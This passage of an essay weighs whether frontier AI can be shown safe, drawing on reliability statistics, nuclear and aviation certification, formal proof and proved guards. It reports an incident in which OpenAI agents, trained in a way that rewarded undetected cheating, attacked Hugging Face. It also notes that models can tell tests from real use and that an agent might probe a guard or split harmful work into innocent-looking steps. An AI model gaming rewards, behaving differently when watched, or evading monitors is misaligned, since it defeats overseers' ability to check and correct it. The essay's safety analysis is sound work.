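People who want to wait can accept all of this and draw the opposite conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor ask when a state may restrict people's freedom, so they expect the state to justify the restriction. Under a licensing system, the applicant has to supply the evidence, and an unreliable estimate is a reason to refuse the licence. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether frontier AI should need a licence, as a nuclear reactor does, or be free to release, like ordinary software. The severity of the possible harm favours requiring a licence, even if nobody can estimate how likely that harm is.

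Observable events might give more reliable estimates. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* proposes measuring, for example, the conditions under which models behave deceptively, much as nuclear regulators track core damage instead of deaths. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project in which AI forecasters also predict smaller disasters, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. A good record of predicting small disasters would be useful, but it would be weaker evidence about a kind of disaster that had never happened.

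### When severity replaces probability

Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* objects to treating the possibility of extinction as a reason to accept almost any preventive measure, because we can infer little about an outcome's probability from its severity. It gives the example of 1942, when scientists on the American atomic bomb project worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the atmosphere would lose energy faster than the reaction could release it, and the first test went ahead three years later.

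The objection is sound, but the example also supports waiting. The scientists developing the bomb did the calculation themselves before the test, and they could do it because they understood the reactions involved. This reply therefore deals with an unlimited worst case only when someone understands the mechanism well enough to estimate its probability.

### Examining one pathway at a time

The two writers in Breakthrough Journal would rather examine particular routes to disaster than debate extinction. They claim no expertise in AI, but they have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from apocalyptic ones. They explain the Hugging Face attack without assuming the agents had motives. Training had rewarded cheating that went undetected. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and enormous computing budgets in a poorly secured environment, with some standard safeguards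 switched off.

The Breakthrough writers also criticise a 2025 RAND Corporation study of how AI might cause extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war as a cause because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, but found it plausible that AI could secretly produce enough powerful greenhouse gases to do so. The Breakthrough writers ask why an AI that could secretly commandeer so much industry couldn't also make more warheads. They add that a nuclear war would be unthinkable even if it left survivors, and conclude that extinction is the wrong standard for AI safety.

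Their approach partly meets the conditions of an understood mechanism and a limited worst case. It can also make failures more independent. A DNA synthesiser that rejects dangerous orders doesn't share a chatbot's training, so a mistake in the chatbot won't also disable the synthesiser's safeguard. If the chatbot can't alter the controller, the protection also depends less on how the chatbot behaves. But engineers can protect only the pathways they have thought of, as Fukushima's operators discovered, and a new model may open others.

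The Breakthrough writers compare the 2026 incidents to test flights, which push prototypes to their limits so that engineers can find faults before passengers board. They say that every high-profile incident involved models in training or testing, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. This is some reassurance about released products. But test pilots are supposed to keep bystanders out of danger, and Hugging Face was not part of OpenAI's test. Aircraft engineers also certify the design they tested, whereas an AI developer may soon replace the model it tested.

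### The cost of waiting

Delay could lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* lists over a million fewer deaths from disease and a ten-year increase in life expectancy among the forecast gains from rapid progress.

If all eight billion people alive gained ten years of life, the total gain would be 80 billion years. The institute's experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe eight percentage points higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow. Even if that catastrophe killed everyone and each person lost 40 years, the expected loss from the added risk would be about 26 billion years. Rapid progress looks worthwhile on these figures, but the calculation ignores everyone who would have been born later, and it counts the ten years as lost if progress is delayed,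 when many people would still get them later.

The benefits lost by delaying AI are a reason to accept more risk, but they aren't evidence that the risk is low, so they don't meet any of the six conditions. British regulators consider such benefits only when the risk is below their upper limit. Low forecasts of AI risk are not a good reason to skip regulation either, because some of the forecasters expected early disasters to prompt governments to act before AI killed a tenth of humanity.

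The losses from waiting would depend on how long it lasted. Developers could keep a model unchanged for longer, and governments could give a regulator the power to refuse a release, without any scientific breakthrough. It could take much longer to understand how models fail, or to build safeguards that a more capable model can't get around.

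## Can very low failure rates be shown by testing and experience?

A developer who wants to deploy a system without a proof has to show in some other way that it rarely fails. The most direct way is to run the system and count its failures. This works well for fairly frequent failures, but the rarer a failure is, the longer the test has to be.

### Three billion hours without a failure

Suppose a system has the same small probability p of failing in every hour of use, whatever happened in earlier hours. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is

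(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

A clean record doesn't reveal p exactly, because a fairly unreliable system may simply have been lucky. At 95% confidence, an engineer rejects only those values of p that would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies e^(−pn) = 0.05. This makes pn equal to the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 hours without a failure, the engineer can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000 per hour. Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure, which goes back to Concorde, is one per billion flight hours. Showing that a system meets that limit would take 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one unit running day and night, or 340 years for a thousand units. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

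Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar calculation at NASA for a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for over 1.1 million years, on average, before failing. Testing ten thousand copies at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten.

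Testing is much more useful for a system that acts rarely. Flight control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so an hour of flight contains at least 36,000 chances to fail. If a system receives one input a month and a tester can run each case in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's test takes 16 days. A reactor's emergency shutdown system also rarely has to act, and 30,000 tests without a failure would support a claim that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

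*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s did not let engineers assume better than that figure for safety-critical software. Designers who needed more had to add separate protection. Requirements for whole protection systems have since become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) reports that the protection system of Sizewell B had needed a failure probability of 1 in 10 million per demand, while that of a newer reactor proposed for Britain needed 1 in a billion.

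### Repairs, copies and simulations

Developers usually repair a fault once a test exposes it and then carry on testing, so they might hope to predict the final failure rate from how quickly the program improves. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of its inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after the sixth. If it had kept improving at the same pace, the developers would have needed to remove 23 faults to meet the ten-hour target, and the last would have taken about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

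The returns from testing diminish because frequent faults show up early and rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini followed a command and control system from its 40th failure to its 130th. Total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair may also introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the one it removed, so engineers have to run the repaired program for a long time to regain confidence in it.

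Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version failed on one input in a million and the failures were independent, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs, and Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are hard for every team, so different versions tend to fail on the same ones. Testing also can't show that the versions are independent enough, because joint failures have to be extremely rare and testers would have to wait just as long to see one.

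Computers have become much faster since 1993, and Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that simulation had made far longer tests feasible. They also rejected the fixed limits, such as 1 in 10,000, that others had attributed to them, because how much testing can show depends on the system and the budget. In a very long simulated test, the main doubt shifts from the number of hours to whether the simulator resembles the real world and whether the program that checks the answers can detect a wrong one.

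### What an engineer believes beforehand

The 3/n rule ignores everything an engineer knew before the test. Bayesian statistics starts from those beliefs and updates them on the results. Littlewood and Strigini began with an observer who knows nothing and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the system will run for another t hours is

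t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of lasting a million hours is about 0.1%.

They admit that assuming total ignorance is unrealistic, because engineers usually know something about how a program was written. They therefore asked what someone would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system had a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In their example, the observer must already give it a 46% chance before the test. The test adds only four percentage points, so the rest of the confidence has to come from something other than the test.

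Prior evidence can help more when it concerns whether a program has any dangerous faults. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 2011 that good development practice aims to avoid and remove faults, so it is evidence that a program is free of faults rather than evidence of a particular failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, which uses this kind of evidence, the engineer states only the beliefs she can defend and assumes the worst about everything else.

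Suppose she can defend 90% confidence that a program has no dangerous fault, but has no idea how often it would fail if it had one. Let x be the probability that a faulty program passes a test of a given length. It would then pass two such tests in a row with probability x². Once the program has passed one test, its chance of getting through another equal period is

(0.9 + 0.1x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x).

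The lowest value of this is about 97%, when x is just under a half. A more frequent fault would probably have shown up in the test, and a rarer one would probably stay hidden for the next period as well. The table gives the guaranteed chances for other starting beliefs, with the ignorant observer for comparison.

| Confidence beforehand that there is no dangerous fault | Chance of another equal period without failure | Chance of ten more periods | Chance of never failing |
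|---|---|---|---|
| None (all failure rates equally plausible) | 50% | 9% | 0% |
| 50% | At least 83% | At least 60% | At least 50% |
| 90% | At least 97% | At least 93% | At least 90% |
| 99% | At least 99.7% | At least 99.3% | At least 99% |

This could remove the need for the 3 billion hours. If a failure occurs once per billion hours on average, a fleet that flies 90 million hours in its working life has about a 91% chance of never suffering it. An engineer who was 91% confident that the software had no fault that could cause this failure could claim the same chance for the fleet without measuring a failure rate.

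The 91% is hard to justify. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after ten flawless programs the next would have a 92% chance of being flawless. But it would take decades of service to learn that the first ten were flawless, and the calculation assumes that the eleventh is the same kind of program. Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

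Formal proof is an obvious source of this kind of confidence, so someone who favours proof could accept all the statistics here and argue that tests are useful mainly as a check on the proof. Engineers would still have to know how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting that data.

Engineers disagree about what to do when the evidence can't show that a failure rate is low enough. Some reject failure probabilities for design faults and think that demanding them encourages self-deception. Others defend aviation's rules, which require good development practice rather than proof of a failure rate, by arguing that a one-in-a-billion rate is impossible to show. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists even if nobody quantifies it, and that a calculation showing weak grounds for confidence is useful to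 decision-makers. This seems right, provided that nobody mistakes the calculated probability for a measurement.

### Why airliners are reliable anyway

*Design for Validation* called it premature for the Airbus A320 to make airliners dependent on flight-critical software, and quoted a British aviation official who conceded that his agency could not fully verify the software. Butler and Finelli warned that major disasters would almost certainly become more frequent unless engineers greatly changed how they designed and verified life-critical systems.

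Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no modern aircraft has had an accident because its software failed to meet its requirements. They attribute the failures that did occur to incorrect or incomplete requirements. Developers mostly relied on code reviews, automated analysis and tests, and used very little formal proof.

Downer (2024), who studies how societies come to trust dangerous technologies, tries to explain this success in *Rational Accidents*. He thinks that engineers shouldn't be able to achieve such reliability through analysis alone, because every test and model simplifies the world. To make a system fail less than once in 10,000 hours, engineers have to anticipate whatever might go wrong in that time, including odd combinations of weather, wear and software inputs. Each further factor of ten requires them to anticipate events ten times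 as rare. If the target is one failure in a billion hours, something they misunderstood is likely to matter.

Downer's answer is that manufacturers learned from accidents. *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* explains that they calculated whatever they could, then spent decades investigating crashes and near misses to find what their models had left out. The lessons continued to apply because the aircraft changed slowly. Manufacturers delayed or gave up commercially promising materials and technologies, since a radically different aircraft would have made much of the old experience irrelevant. Early aviation provided plenty of accidents to learn from. There were 51 fatal airline crashes in 1929, and Downer calculates in *Book Review* that the same rate per mile would now mean over 7,000 a year.

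The 3/n rule supports part of this account. If 1,000 aircraft of one type fly 90 million hours over their service lives without a particular failure, that record supports a rate of about 1 in 30 million per hour, still more than 30 times the permitted rate. The world's airlines together fly perhaps 77 million hours a year, assuming two hours a flight, so they would need about 39 years to accumulate the 3 billion failure-free hours that the rule requires for the permitted rate. No single design could supply that much evidence, so experience can support the permitted rate only if successive generations of aircraft are similar enough for their records to be combined.

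Downer calls rigorous analysis and oversight vital, and claims only that they stop being enough well before a billion hours. But if he is even partly right, an industry that copied aviation's certification process without its decades of service experience would not match aviation's reliability. He argues that aviation's practices are much harder to transfer to other technologies than people assume.

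### The pilots in the 737 MAX assessment

The Boeing 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that had flown since the 1960s. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

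When Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, it assumed that the pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it with an existing procedure, so it rated the failure as less than catastrophic. The FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures therefore didn't apply, and Boeing could leave the system dependent on one sensor. But Boeing's simulator tests with pilots didn't reproduce the other warnings that a faulty sensor would set off. The crews who died faced several alarms at once, and Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals.

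Testing against the specification would not have exposed this mistake, and neither would a proof that the code was correct, because MCAS did what its designers had specified. Bloomfield and Rushby call the crashes a typical but egregious case of a hazard that the requirements didn't deal with. The engineer who is 90% confident that a program is fault-free would have to count such errors among the possible faults, and good programming is hardly evidence against them.

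Early service provided little evidence of safety either. The MAX had carried passengers for 17 months before the first crash. Even half a million hours without an accident would have supported only a claim that the rate was below 6 per million hours, which is thousands of times the permitted rate. The case also complicates Downer's argument for slow change. The MAX was based on the 737, which had half a century of service, and that record may have made a small change look safer than it was. Downer notes that regulators can never define exactly what counts as a light modification.

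### Models that change every few months

Heavy use gives frontier models one advantage over aircraft. A popular model can handle more conversations in a week than airlines make flights in a decade, so its developer has a good chance of learning quickly about any common failure.

That record belongs to one version, however, so engineers have to start counting again when the developer replaces it. They could instead treat successive models as products of one method. If a company had released ten models and none had caused a catastrophe, the formula for repeated success would give a 1 in 12 chance that the next one will. That figure is crude because it assumes no prior knowledge. It also assumes that the models are alike, but developers build each new model to do things the last one couldn't, and some of those new abilities may be dangerous.

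The way people use a system also changes after release. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers have no method for predicting reliability in one setting from tests in another. A company might test a model as a chatbot, and a customer might then give it access to a bank account or let it run unattended for days. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that models can often tell a test from ordinary use, so good behaviour in the test may not continue after release.

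Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that attacks by testers, random trials and similar checks provide very low confidence in such models, because no theory connects what testers measure to what users need to know. They don't reject the checks, which do find faults.

### A million clean test runs

Suppose a developer gives a model a million tasks and finds no dangerous output. If the tasks are a random sample of those the model will face and the grading is reliable, the 3/n rule supports a rate below 3 per million tasks. How many dangerous outputs that rate would still allow depends on how much people use the model.

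| Tasks per year | Dangerous outputs per year that the test can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.003, or one in about 330 years |
| 1 million | 3 |
| 10 billion | 30,000 |

This could be excellent evidence for a specialist tool that a hospital uses 1,000 times a year, but for a model that performs 10 billion tasks a year, it would still allow up to about 80 dangerous outputs a day. The developer would need about three failure-free tests for every future use to claim that fewer than one failure is likely over the model's whole life.

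The test supports an even weaker claim if its assumptions fail. The million tasks might be 1,000 scenarios, each reworded 1,000 times. If the model treats every version of a scenario alike, the evidence is closer to that from 1,000 tests, which would give a limit of 3 per 1,000. If the grader misses half of the dangerous outputs, the limit doubles to 6 per million. If it can't recognise a certain kind of danger, the test provides no evidence about that kind.

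Deliberate misuse is even harder to test for. If one task in 10 million comes from somebody capable of building a biological weapon, a random sample of a million tasks has only about a 10% chance of including such a task. Testers should write such requests themselves, but the results will cover only the attacks they thought of.

A test that finds a failure is much more informative than one that finds none. Suppose a developer claimed that a model produced dangerous outputs once in a billion tasks. If that were true, the chance of seeing one in a million tasks would be about 1 in 1,000, so a single dangerous output in a test of that size would make the claim very hard to defend. Testing can therefore justify refusing or withdrawing a model much more easily than it can justify accepting one for uses where failure could be catastrophic.

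Developers can also design the system so that nobody has to trust the model to that degree. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a guard, much like the gatekeeper that Omohundro proposed. If the guard's job is narrow enough for 30,000 realistic tests, passing them all would support a miss rate below 1 in 10,000. If the model attempts something dangerous in at most 3 tasks per million, a dangerous action would then get past the guard in at most about 3 tasks per 10 billion. This assumes that the model and the guard fail independently and that the model doesn't look for gaps in the guard.

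## Where proof has been used, and what it cost

Testing can't support the strongest claims about reliability, so engineers and regulators have sometimes asked for proof, mostly for small programs that many lives depend on. An early case in Canada shows how expensive proof can be when the regulator asks for it only after the software is finished.

### Darlington's shutdown software

The Darlington nuclear station near Toronto has four reactors, each with two independent shutdown systems. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. In the 1980s the owner, Ontario Hydro, decided to let software alone determine when to trigger them, which no Canadian plant had done before. *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) reports that the company expected this to save about C$1 million.

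By 1987 the developers had written the software and tested it extensively, but the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, found the documents too unclear to review. It hired the computer scientist David Parnas, who recommended restructuring the code. Ontario Hydro refused because it thought rewriting working code would be more dangerous than keeping it. In 1989 the two sides agreed on a mathematical inspection instead.

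One team wrote the requirements as tables that gave the correct output for every combination of inputs, much like the table of commands for the two valves. A second team worked backwards from the code to produce tables of what the program actually did. A third team compared the two sets and investigated every difference. They did this by hand, drawing up the tables in Microsoft Excel. In *Parnas Tables*, a talk about his time on the project, Kelly shows a routine with 34 executable lines that needed about 21 pages of tables.

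Craigen and colleagues estimate that the verification took 35 person-years and cost C$4 million, a quarter of the C$16 million spent on the shutdown computers. The delay probably cost far more. They estimate that problems with the shutdown system held up the licence for at least two or three months, at C$20 million a month in interest, though Parnas pointed out that vibration and faulty bearings had also delayed the station. Kelly gives higher figures for the verification, over $18 million in one place and more than $30 million in another. The lower figure seems to assume that 60 people worked 60 hours a week for a year at $100 an hour, but Craigen and colleagues report a peak of 25 to 30 people, so their estimate is more believable.

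People who took part still disagreed about whether the work had made the reactors safer. Parnas said it exposed a major error, caused by an ambiguous document, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Craigen and colleagues report that the developers changed the code in a few cases where safety was at issue. Kelly saw no increase in safety, and complained that the inspectors had ignored the compiler, the timing and the kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory and hardware. An engineer in charge of the requirements tables thought the tables made the system clearer but the proofs added little except to convince the regulator. At most three people had worked on those tables, so much of the benefit may have come from one of the cheaper parts of the work.

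The regulator allowed full power in February 1990, after the mathematical inspection, random testing and a hazard analysis. It wrote to Ontario Hydro that the software was acceptable for the present but unsuitable in the longer term, and told the company to redesign it. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, explain that the licence allowed no changes to the shutdown systems in the meantime. Judging even a small change might have meant repeating the entire verification. A licence like that would be almost useless to a frontier AI developer, who expects to replace a model within months.

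For the redesign, engineers confined each likely change to one part of the program. They also proved results for ranges of values, so that operators could adjust a setting within its range without a new proof. The regulator audited one part of the finished work, and the developers couldn't predict which. Lawford and Wassyng complain that people cite the cost of the original verification to dismiss the method. Wassyng worked on that verification, so he isn't neutral, but the complaint is fair because much of the expense came from inventing a method while a finished power station waited for its licence.

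### Sizewell B's two protection systems

Britain's regulator faced a similar problem at Sizewell B, a reactor in Suffolk, but the design depended less on software. A minister told Parliament that a computer-based primary system would protect against every fault the designers had considered, and a secondary system without computers would protect against the more likely ones (Hansard, 1989). Hansard's *Sizewell B* records that inspectors would not let the operator use the primary system's software until the operator had made an acceptable safety case. *Software-based protection for Sizewell B* (Hunns and Wainwright, 1992) describes a special procedure that the inspectorate developed for judging such software.

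Analysts examined the primary system's code with MALPAS, a tool that converts a program into mathematical form so that they can compare it with its specification. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) indicates by its title that they did this after the code was written. Ward also cites work by the operator's engineers on showing that the instructions stored in the memory chips matched the source code. This addressed one of the gaps Kelly complained about at Darlington, since a compiler can introduce errors into a correct program.

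Even so, British guidance let engineers claim no better than one failure in 10,000 demands for the software, and Sizewell B needed one in 10 million. An independent secondary system that failed once in 1,000 demands would make up the difference:

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000.

The secondary system was unnecessary for the least likely faults because the software would rarely have to respond to them. If a fault occurred once in 10,000 years and the software failed to respond once in 10,000 times, an accident would happen about once in 100 million years.

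British regulators have kept this combination. For the UK EPR, the design being built at Hinkley Point C, ONR wanted both statistical testing and static analysis, and a justification of the reliability figures for each protection system alone and for all of them together. In its assessment of a more recent design, ONR describes a separate hardwired protection system as up-to-date good practice and evidence that such a system is reasonably practicable. Proof is still used too. Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software* (2020) reports that the engineering firm Atkins was to analyse Hinkley Point C's protection software before fuel loading. Atkins expected this to be the largest proof yet with MALPAS.

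### A driverless metro in Paris

Proof was much cheaper on the driverless line 14 of the Paris metro, which opened in 1998. Its builder, Matra Transport, had been experimenting with formal methods for years and planned the software around a proof from the start.

Matra used the B method, in which engineers begin with an abstract rule, such as that two trains must never occupy the same section of track. They add detail in stages, proving at each stage that the more detailed model still satisfies the rule, until a tool can translate the model into code. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who invented the method, later reported that the safety software contained about 86,000 lines of code and required 27,800 proofs. The tool completed more than nine in ten of the proofs automatically, and the rest took only about seven months of labour. That figure excludes the work of writing the models, which were about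 115,000 lines long.

Testers found no faults in the proved software after the proofs were complete. But the proofs couldn't ensure that the computers would calculate correctly. Matra therefore attached a check code to each value so that a corrupted calculation would stop the train.

Railways suit this approach because the dangerous events are easy to define and a stationary train is usually safe. The method has also spread to other fields. *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek, 2024) describes successes in chip-making machinery and cloud security.

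### Proving the kernel and the compiler

Researchers later proved the parts that Darlington's inspectors had taken on trust. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a proof of seL4, a kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. They proved that the code does only what its specification allows, which rules out crashes and several common kinds of security flaw.

The proof took about 20 person-years, compared with about two for designing and writing the kernel. Roughly nine of the 20 went into tools and methods that others could reuse, and the team estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take six. Testing and use had already found 16 faults in the C code, and the proof exposed another 144, few of them subtle.

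In 2009, the team assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and a few hundred lines of assembly code were correct. Researchers later proved that the compiled program matched the C code for one type of processor, so the compiler no longer had to be trusted there. Changing the code still took a lot of work. One new feature affected less than 5% of the code, but the team needed about a person-year to repair the proof.

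Xavier Leroy's team in France wrote a C compiler called CompCert and proved that the machine instructions it produces behave as the original program requires. By 2009 this had taken about three person-years. CompCert is a good target for proof because its specification is unusually clear. The translated program must do what the original does. The proof depends on a precise description of what C programs mean and how the processor behaves. It doesn't show that the original program is correct.

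### What testers found in proved software

Two studies supply some of the data that Littlewood and Strigini found missing, on how often proved properties turn out to be false.

Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues (2011) wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and checked that the compiled versions all gave the same output. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested translated some programs wrongly. In CompCert, the errors they found were in parts that the proof didn't cover. After CompCert's developers fixed these, the testers found no more wrong translations in about six years of computing time. They found many bugs in the stage of the other compilers that rearranges code to make it faster, but none in CompCert's version, which Leroy's team had proved correct.

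Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three distributed systems that had been proved correct. Such systems run on several computers and must keep their records consistent even if one computer fails. Fonseca's team found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the code that connected the proved program to the network, the disk and other software, where the developers had made assumptions that didn't always hold. A proof might assume, for example, that the operating system delivers a message whole, when it can cut a long one short. Three bugs were in the specifications and two in the tools that checked the proofs. The researchers found no bugs in the protocols that keep the computers consistent, which are hard to get right and were the main subject of the proofs.

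This is good evidence that proof works on what it covers. The testers couldn't rule out rarer bugs, and neither study gives a failure rate that an engineer could use in a fault tree. But the results suggest that once developers have a proof, they should spend most of their remaining effort on its assumptions. A proof about an AI system connected to email, websites and other people's software would depend on many more assumptions than a proof about a distributed database.

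### How far neural-network proofs reach

Neural networks can be verified too, if they are small and the property is simple. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of 45 networks designed to advise drones on avoiding collisions. Each had 300 artificial neurons, or simple calculating units. One property was that if another aircraft was far away and much slower, the network's score for "no danger" would stay within a fixed limit.

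Each neuron in these networks passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. For any given pattern of which neurons pass on their numbers, the network reduces to simple equations that a computer can check. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, far too many to check one by one. Katz and colleagues' tool ruled out large groups of patterns at once, but some checks still took hours.

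Faster tools calculate a range for each neuron's output instead. Suppose two neurons pass on the same input, which lies between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one output from the other. The result is always 0. A tool that records only the two ranges calculates that the result lies between −1 and 1, so it can't prove that the result stays below 0.5. More precise methods keep track of how the neurons are related, but they need more computation, and the errors tend to grow with every layer of a large network.

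For image classifiers, researchers usually prove that slightly changing a particular picture won't change its label, and they have done this for networks with millions of weights. But a proof about one photograph of a stop sign doesn't cover other photographs, and nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels are stop signs. *Formal methods + AI*, an undated post by the verification company Galois, says that most methods handle only relatively small trained models and that defining the specification may be the hardest part. Galois has had more success with networks for insulin pumps, where it can check predictions against known facts about the body.

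Large language models are hard to verify partly because they can have a trillion weights. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments also has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 fragments. A tool that could cover all of them would still need a definition of a harmful answer. Verifying that correcting a spelling mistake doesn't change the model's answer would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the answer is safe.

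### AI-written proofs and the cost test

Proofs have been expensive mainly because experts had to write them, and AI can now do some of that work. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) tested whether language models could write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in much of the proof automatically, but on only 27% in Lean, where the author usually has to write more of the proof. On a separate set of Dafny tasks that required only the proof, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

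These results are a year old and models have improved considerably, so the success rates probably understate what AI could do by late 2026. But most of the tasks were far smaller than a kernel or a reactor's protection system. The scores also don't measure how much an owner would save on a complete proof, including what it pays people to check the specification, and the cost test depends on that saving.

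At roughly £150,000 per person-year, an effort like seL4's 20 person-years would cost £3 million. In the earlier example of a chemical plant that exposes 200 people to risk, the owner had to buy a proof only if it cost £360,000 or less, so they could refuse this one. If AI cut the price by nine tenths, to £300,000, the owner would have to buy it, though neither the plant nor the law had changed. A developer's claim that a proof costs too much may therefore stop being true, and regulators should ask developers to justify it again as prices fall.

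Making proofs easier to produce would help most when software changes. Darlington's licence froze the software because nobody wanted to repeat the inspection, but an owner who could repair a proof overnight could update the program and keep the assurance. The specification will probably see a smaller reduction in work, because a person still has to notice what it leaves out. For example, if it requires only that a program return a list in alphabetical order, an AI can satisfy it with a program that always returns an empty list.

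### Proving the guard instead of the model

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that engineers should leave the network unproved and treat it as an untrusted black box. Engineers would check its behaviour from outside while it runs, and assure the whole system in the setting where people will use it. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this "safe use of AI" with attempts to make "safe AI", which they think rarely produce credible assurance.

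Bloomfield and Rushby also criticise guaranteed safe AI for covering only three of the eight steps in ordinary safety engineering. They say it does not explicitly include identifying hazards or checking that the safety requirements deal with all of them, which are among the hardest steps. The same criticism applies to a proved guard if its designers choose the wrong thing to check.

A guard is most useful when checking an answer is easier than producing it. A reactor's protection system can compare a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow, with safe limits and shut the reactor down if any measurement crosses its limit. It doesn't have to predict everything that happens in the core. The small program that checks an AI-written proof is a guard of the same kind.

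A guard can also limit the damage without judging the model's decisions. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its bills, and a short program blocks any payment that goes to an unapproved supplier or would take the day's total above £20,000. If engineers prove that program correct and the agent has no other access to the bank account, they can show that the company can't lose more than £20,000 a day through the agent's payments, without estimating the agent's failure rate.

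seL4 can enforce this kind of separation. In a project funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, engineers installed it on an unmanned Boeing helicopter and gave hired attackers control of one part of the onboard software. The attackers couldn't get from there to the flight controls.

What a simple guard can't check varies with the task.

| AI system | What a simple guard can check | What it would miss |
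|---|---|---|
| Agent that pays bills | Supplier, amount and daily total | A bill for goods that never arrived |
| Delivery planner | Vehicle loads and drivers' hours | A road that flooded this morning |
| Proof writer | Whether each step follows from the rules | A specification that omits the real danger |
| Assistant that finds software flaws | Whether the user has an approved account | An approved user who plans an attack |

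The last of these is the hardest. The same correct description of a software flaw can help the software's owner repair it and a criminal exploit it. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that correct behaviour is difficult to specify or check for in general-purpose agents, and that a system's capabilities can lead to harm even when nothing has failed. An agent might also divide a harmful project into steps that each look innocent.

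Developers can use another AI model as the guard, but then both the guard and the model it checks are unproved. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend making the two as different as possible, but warn that nobody can say how much reliability this adds in a particular case. The guard must also avoid blocking too much legitimate work. Suppose a model performs 10 billion tasks a year and one in 10 million is a serious attempt at harm. A guard that catches 99% of those attempts and wrongly blocks one harmless task in 1,000 will miss ten attempts a year and block about 10 million harmless tasks. Customers will complain about the blocked tasks, so the developer will be tempted to relax the guard, even though any missed attempt could be a catastrophe.

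Engineers can sometimes avoid this by putting the guard where the harm has to happen, such as at a bank or a DNA synthesiser, so that it checks a payment or a sequence instead of a conversation. That doesn't help when the conversation itself causes the harm, as when a model persuades someone to reveal a password.

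## Driverless cars: learned software accepted without proof

Driverless cars are the closest precedent for accepting frontier AI without proof. They use neural networks to recognise pedestrians and predict what other drivers will do. Nobody can prove that a car will always notice a pedestrian, and a mistake can kill someone within seconds. Regulators have let the cars carry passengers anyway. Alphabet's Waymo has about 4,000 of them in more than ten American cities and provides over 500,000 paid trips a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

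### What the law requires

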